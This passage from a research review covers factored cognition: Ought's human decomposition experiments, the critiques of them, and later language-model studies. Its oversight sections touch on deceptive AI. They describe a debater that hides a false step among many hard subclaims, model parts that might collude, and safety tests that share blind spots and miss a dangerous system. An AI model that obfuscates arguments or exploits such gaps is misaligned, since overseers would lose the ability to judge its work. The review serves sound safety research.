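Relay's players also had little chance to improve. Ought found that people needed several attempts before they learned to make a small contribution and leave the next player in a better position, instead of pushing ahead as far as they could. The 281 attempts average fewer than three per person, and a minority of players made many of them, so many people probably stopped before they had learned this. Skill also varied widely, and some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, which makes it hard to tell whether a chain failed because of the decomposition or the players. Ought began running Relay with small teams to address these problems.

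### The missing comparison

Neither experiment had a comparison group of similar people who spent the same total hours on the same questions, with each person free to follow a question from start to finish. Without such a group, it is impossible to separate the harm from dividing the work from the effects of low skill, little practice or short sessions. The estimates of how long one person would take are rough and cannot replace a measured comparison.

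In July, Ought had in mind a trial with a more precise comparison, between an isolated group and a single person who did the entire recursive breakdown. Both would have had the overhead of writing out questions and answers, but only the group would have lost context between workspaces, so a large gap between their results would have pointed to lost context as the cause. Ought reported no such comparison at the end of the year.

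### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth used Relay as evidence that people are bad at dividing up hard thinking. He called his post an uncharitable rant and warned that it conveyed his intuitions and not his considered opinion. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and began his argument with real ones, which he thought fail because good coordination is scarce, even though most people in them are honestly trying to help.

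One of his examples was a contract drafted by a business owner, who knows what the business needs, and a lawyer, who knows the law. He expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a much better contract than the two together. For centuries, people have had strong economic reasons to solve this kind of problem, but he saw no good general solution.

Wentworth praised Ought for testing the idea anyway. He then gave one participant's account of Relay, in which players spent their turns catching up, repeated each other's work and made little cumulative progress, until one person ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone. He concluded that "the humans utterly failed to factor the problems well".

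The long notes and the low number of solutions fit this account, but the chain on Prize Strings does not, because its players built on each other's work. Wentworth also thought the turns had lasted about five minutes, half their real length. More importantly, he did not discuss Mosaic, the experiment that used trees like those in HCH. Because Relay's players could see the whole puzzle and all the earlier notes, Relay is good evidence about how hard it is to hand over unfinished work, but weaker evidence about whether people can split a problem into self-contained parts.

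Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, replied that people could go on endlessly finding real-world examples for and against factorization. The officer thought it more interesting to discuss how results should change researchers' views, including what preregistration (publishing predictions and plans before an experiment) would look like in this field. Wentworth answered that the existing world provides far more evidence than new experiments do, at far lower cost. He added that decomposition can help to align AI only if it works for the large majority of real problems.

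Stuhlmüller objected to the post's form because a deliberately one-sided rant leaves other people to correct its errors and work out a balanced view. Wentworth accepted the criticism but thought the benefits of writing quickly outweighed it. Neither member of Ought's staff challenged Wentworth's account of Relay.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, questioned the comparison with bureaucracies because a company has to train each new employee, whereas one AI model can fill every position in a tree. Working out an elaborate way of cooperating would therefore take the same effort however large the tree became. Wentworth found this convincing, but replied that if so much depends on it, testing such methods on people should be a high priority. Shah also argued that repeated amplification would approximate groups far larger than any human organisation,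 using strategies that no real organisation can. Wentworth was not persuaded, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Shah predicted Relay's difficulties before anyone played. For one hard puzzle, he expected a chain to take more than 50 times as long as he would need alone, which meant about 1,500 players. On an easier puzzle, he could imagine the fifth player ignoring the first four and working out the answer alone. Shah was hopeful about decomposition, yet he expected much the same outcome that Wentworth found typical of real companies. Because the result fits both views so well, it gives little reason to switch from one to the other.

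### What would have counted against the hypothesis

*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduced a mathematical study of factored cognition. In its discussion thread, someone asked whether iterated amplification might work even if no group of newcomers working in short turns could ever solve the hardest exercise in a textbook. Shah agreed that it might. He did not expect a small number of people to solve such exercises without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought had expected it either, because Ought had talked from early on about using automation to make trees larger. He thought Ought tended to try things whose success would help make a case for safety, rather than things whose failure would show that factored cognition could not work.

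This is a fair reading of Ought's plans, and it means that failure on the textbook exercises among Stuhlmüller's challenge problems would have been weak evidence against the method. Experiments by hand could not test the larger claim about big automated trees. That claim is also hard to refute because it requires only that some good way to divide the work exists, so the failure of one strategy doesn't rule out the others. Wentworth instead started from the requirement that nearly every problem must be divisible, which made each failure stronger evidence against the method.

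The narrower claim, that a group working in pieces can match one person, was easier to test. SAT questions suit such a test because the participants could presumably answer them alone in a few minutes, without large trees or automation. There would have been substantial evidence against the claim if a practised, stable group with several hours per question under a character limit still often gave wrong answers where similar people working alone were right, and more time and new strategies did not close the gap. Short sessions and unskilled players could not have explained that result. Success would have been only modest evidence for the method, since the questions do not require anyone to learn a new subject.

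Even this test would have needed more work than Ought did in 2018. At one to two hours of labour per question, Mosaic's 50 hours would have covered only 25 to 50 questions, with no time for practice or discussion. In December Ought expected its experiments to remain exploratory for at least a few more months. During 2019 it changed the task from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces.

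## Evidence from judging arguments in pieces and from language models

In March 2019, Ought switched to judging answers in pieces, which it called factored evaluation. Before, a participant might have had to list all the nouns in a sentence. Afterward, the participant saw two proposed answers and had to pick the better one, using sub-questions if the choice was too hard to make directly.

### Why Ought changed the task

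Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the size of the trees as one reason for the change, since producing an answer of any interesting complexity took an extremely large tree. Ought could shrink the tree by letting oracles answer for whole branches, and by letting an adversary choose which branches to open in search of one where decomposition failed. But a scheme with experts who answer and an adversary who looks for mistakes is already close to factored evaluation.

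Ought also saw little point in using decomposition to reproduce what a human or machine expert could already do. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, so a group may be able to judge an answer it could not have produced. Judgements are also useful in machine learning, because a judgement that one answer is better than another can serve as a reward. A demonstration gives a model something to imitate but doesn't indicate how bad each departure from it would be.

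In the experiments that Ought described that October, a judge had to answer a question such as what a Pitchfork reviewer thinks of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about 110 words, which was too little to cover the whole review. Two experts had read it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong but plausible one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question again received an honest and a malicious answer, and a different judge chose between them in the same way, until a judge could decide without asking more questions. The experts could lie about everything except the text and position of quotes.

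By then, more than 60 people were working on the experiments for a combined 150-plus hours a week. That was more participant time in one week than in all of Ought's experiments in the second half of 2018. Even so, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. One tree still had no verdict after more than two months, 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments to 22 people. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede everything else. This saves a lot of work, but the verdict depends on the experts choosing a path that settles the dispute.

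Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Instead, many participants found tricks specific to the rules of the game or to the music reviews, and Ought decided to have a few people develop more general strategies full time. The researcher William Saunders suggested having the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format at the start. The next experiment used arguments of this kind, and its judges asked no questions.

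### Judging one step of a short argument

Ought published the results in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020). One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert was at least 90% confident that the claim was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and supporting quotes. A second expert chose quotes that undermined the argument.

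Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Some judges saw a subclaim with quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others assumed that the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and accepted the step if it was above a chosen threshold. If any step was rejected, the whole argument failed. Ought preferred this strict rule because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

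The analysis covers 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought compared the full arguments, which averaged 4.2 steps, with a one-step version that used only quotes and with the claim alone. People who saw only the claim were at chance, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. The table shows results at the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of acceptances correct.

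| What the judges received | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotes, one step | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes, step by step | 91% | 42% | 69% |

With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected 14 other true claims. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. Ought also chose the percentile and threshold separately for each row after seeing the data, so the figures are probably better than a fresh test would give. With the median estimate and a 75% threshold, accuracy on the full arguments fell to 55%. The last two rows differ by only one or two arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether larger trees help.

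The judges caught some bad arguments. At the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the 24 arguments for true claims. But different people gave very different estimates for the same step, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with one to five steps.

Judges accepted the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the characters as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". These phrases referred to immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was spread across the review on Ebert's site. The rebuttal could contain only quotes, totaling up to 200 characters, and no short quote showed that the characters were adults. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed at the setting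 Ought used to study errors. Ought proposed letting the second expert explain what was missing, and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had tried neither.

Ought also warned against applying the results to other claims. Its staff had written both the claims and the arguments, and had chosen claims that suited a two-level argument. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements from people who said they had learned too much.

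### How errors build up

Longer arguments need much more reliable steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, all s steps are right with probability p^s. For 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time, this is about 37%. To reach 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. This assumes that any one mistake ruins the answer, but in some trees a person higher up may notice that a reply makes no sense.

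Checking can improve these odds. If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and someone corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 100 steps are right rises to about 90%. Voting can improve them more. If three people do each step independently and the majority decides, the error rate per step is about 0.03%, and the chance that all 100 steps are right is about 97%.

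Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a vote that continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has only one rival, it wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, about one step in a million goes wrong if the required lead is three votes, and about one in 100 million if it is four. The lead needed for a given overall reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks can be practical.

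Under the formula, a larger lead makes the leading answer less likely to be right when p is below one half. If people are right 40% of the time, a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Voting also fails when people make the same mistake for the same reason. In Ought's experiment, the average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims, so averaging estimates from more judges of the same kind would not have helped. Extra judges also could not have known about the college graduate, because nobody showed judges that part of the review.

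Checking an argument fails when nobody can find the mistake, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the obfuscated arguments problem. In a debate between two AI systems, one can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, and the other may be unable to find the false one even if it knows one exists. Ought's rule of rejecting an argument for its weakest step does not help here. An argument with 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to hold, has no weak step but is more likely than not to contain an error. The paper proposes that one system assign probabilities to the subclaims while the other chooses which to dispute. This reduces the problem but has limits.

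### Does splitting the work improve a model's answers?

Language models can run much larger trees than people can fill by hand. Their use also makes it important to separate the claim that decomposition raises performance, with many small contributions giving better answers than one undivided attempt, from the claim that it lets people supervise work they could not judge as a whole. Ought's experiments on judging arguments were about supervision. Most tests with language models measure performance on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

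In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to break up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system searched Google for answers to the parts and got about 30% of a public set of such questions right, but Ought gave no score for answering the questions without breaking them up. EleutherAI, an open research group, compared the two approaches using GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on arithmetic with nested brackets, such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. When GPT-3 answered directly, it was right 15.4% of the time at the first level of nesting and 1.6% at the third. When examples showed it how to write out each step, it was right 66.4% and 17.2% of the time.

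GPT-3 could see the whole problem throughout, so this test shows the value of writing out steps more than that of isolating them. EleutherAI also tried a branching task, in which the model first listed the smaller calculations it needed and later combined their results. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 22.0% at the first level, but only from zero to 0.9% at the third. In both tasks, the researchers had chosen the method and every step had a correct answer. On word problems, where the model had to choose the calculations itself, its accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing, even with worked examples.

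In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a human developer at Ought worked out how to decompose each task. To describe the placebo used in a medical trial, for example, the developer might have one model call find the relevant section of a paper and another answer from that section. The developer compared the results with known answers, used a viewer to find the call that had gone wrong, and then split or rewrote that step. On test papers held back during development, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing papers. The lower figures are for simpler programs with less decomposition. All three tasks came from Ought's work on Elicit, a research assistant for finding and summarising academic papers, which it had by then turned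 to building.

Meyerson and colleagues tested an extreme case with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led by three votes. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs of confusion that voting might not remove. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

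The researchers had supplied the strategy and defined the steps, and they knew the right move for every position. For comparison with models attempting the whole task undivided, they relied on earlier tests, in which leading reasoning models almost always failed beyond five or six disks. Ought had shown with Affable that recorded human actions could carry out a known algorithm, and this result extends that to workers that sometimes make mistakes, over a very large number of steps. Neither result addresses how to find the algorithm, which Meyerson and colleagues left for future work apart from promising early trials on multiplication.

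In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose how to decompose a task. They stored a long text outside the model's context window, much as Ought used pointers, and the model wrote code to inspect the text and send parts of it to new model calls. The table compares GPT-5 alone with GPT-5 using code, with and without calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini. CodeQA contains questions about large programs, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers draw on several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must classify and count nearly every entry in a long list, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must compare nearly every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100.

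| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code only | With code and sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit into its input. On the first two tasks, code accounted for most of the improvement. Delegation made a bigger difference on the OOLONG tasks, where the model has to interpret many entries and keyword searches work poorly. These results are good evidence that decomposition can raise performance, although Zhang and colleagues scored only final answers and did not have anyone check the steps as the system worked.

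More levels of delegation helped in some cases and hurt in others. With up to three levels, GPT-5 reached 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, while Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to coding mistakes that spread through the sub-calls. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method with two other open models and found that one level improved accuracy on complex tasks but a second level reduced it. Delegation also made simple searches less accurate and increased running times, in one example from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

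Models still benefited from human advice about how to divide the work. On a set of long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it chose its own decomposition, and 65.6% with hints from the researchers. Decomposition without hints sharply lowered scores on some kinds of problem. In mathematics, it cut the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while with hints the score was 32.0%.

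*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) relies even more on human examples. The researchers wrote down how they would approach two or three invented tasks for each benchmark, and turned their notes into five to ten short examples for the model. The resulting system, DOLORES, beat four other ways of organising model calls in 11 of 12 comparisons, with scores 24.8% higher on average than the best alternative. Without the examples, its scores fell by 70% on average. Replacing the examples with written principles gave slightly worse results than giving no guidance at all. Meta-reasoning poses a similar difficulty in Ought's theory, because asking how to approach a problem helps only if someone can give a good answer.

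DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the alternatives. To test whether this explained its success, the researchers gave the strongest alternatives a similar number of tokens by running them repeatedly and taking a vote over the answers. This changed their scores by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not include a plain run of the same model, so the experiment compares ways of dividing work more than it tests division itself. The benchmarks had answers the researchers could verify, but nobody checked each step during a run. The models were well behind the best available in 2026, and stronger ones may need fewer examples.

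*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Splitting a text helps when a model's errors grow faster than the length of the text, as long as the parts do not depend too much on each other and the system combines the replies well. Counting entries in a list meets these conditions, but learning a subject from a textbook probably does not.

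### Can people supervise what they cannot judge whole?

A correct answer from a large tree does not show that a person could have caught a wrong one. Reppert and colleagues made it easier to see which step had failed than it would be in a single opaque run, but their developer always had the correct answer for comparison, which someone supervising a system on a question beyond their own ability would not have. Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps make a system easier to audit and give its parts less opportunity to collude, but they tested neither claim.

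Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested whether making small decisions helps non-experts steer a stronger model. The user wanted a website but could not write a professional specification for it. A model divided the task into a tree of topics, asked the user to choose or rank options on each, and changed the later topics based on the replies. With GPT-5, the final specifications met 67.0% of the user's requirements, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 61.8% and 56.5%.

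This evidence bears directly on supervision and includes a comparison in which the task was not divided. However, another language model played the user in most of the tests, and a further model scored the documents. The users also had an easier job than Ought's judges, because they had to recognise what they wanted and nobody was trying to deceive them.

Other work divides the judging among specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that no single expert can judge in full. It uses labels in which an expert says only that a particular answer is wrong. With enough of these labels, the method can estimate an AI system's accuracy without the correct answers. The estimate is useful for measuring a system, but a user can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is right.

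Evidence from human judges is less encouraging. In two studies reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who used special procedures to oversee a language model did no better than people who simply consulted it. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any such procedure had beaten simple consultation. Factored evaluation would also need to beat simple consultation, but Ought's judges never had the option of talking freely to one honest adviser.

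In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a problem that would remain even if people judged every piece correctly. It arises when someone combines many research results into an estimate of whether an AI system is safe. Suppose ten tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests fail independently, but it may be as high as one in ten if they share the same blind spot. Somebody has to judge how much the tests have in common, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods for splitting up oversight have no good way to do this.
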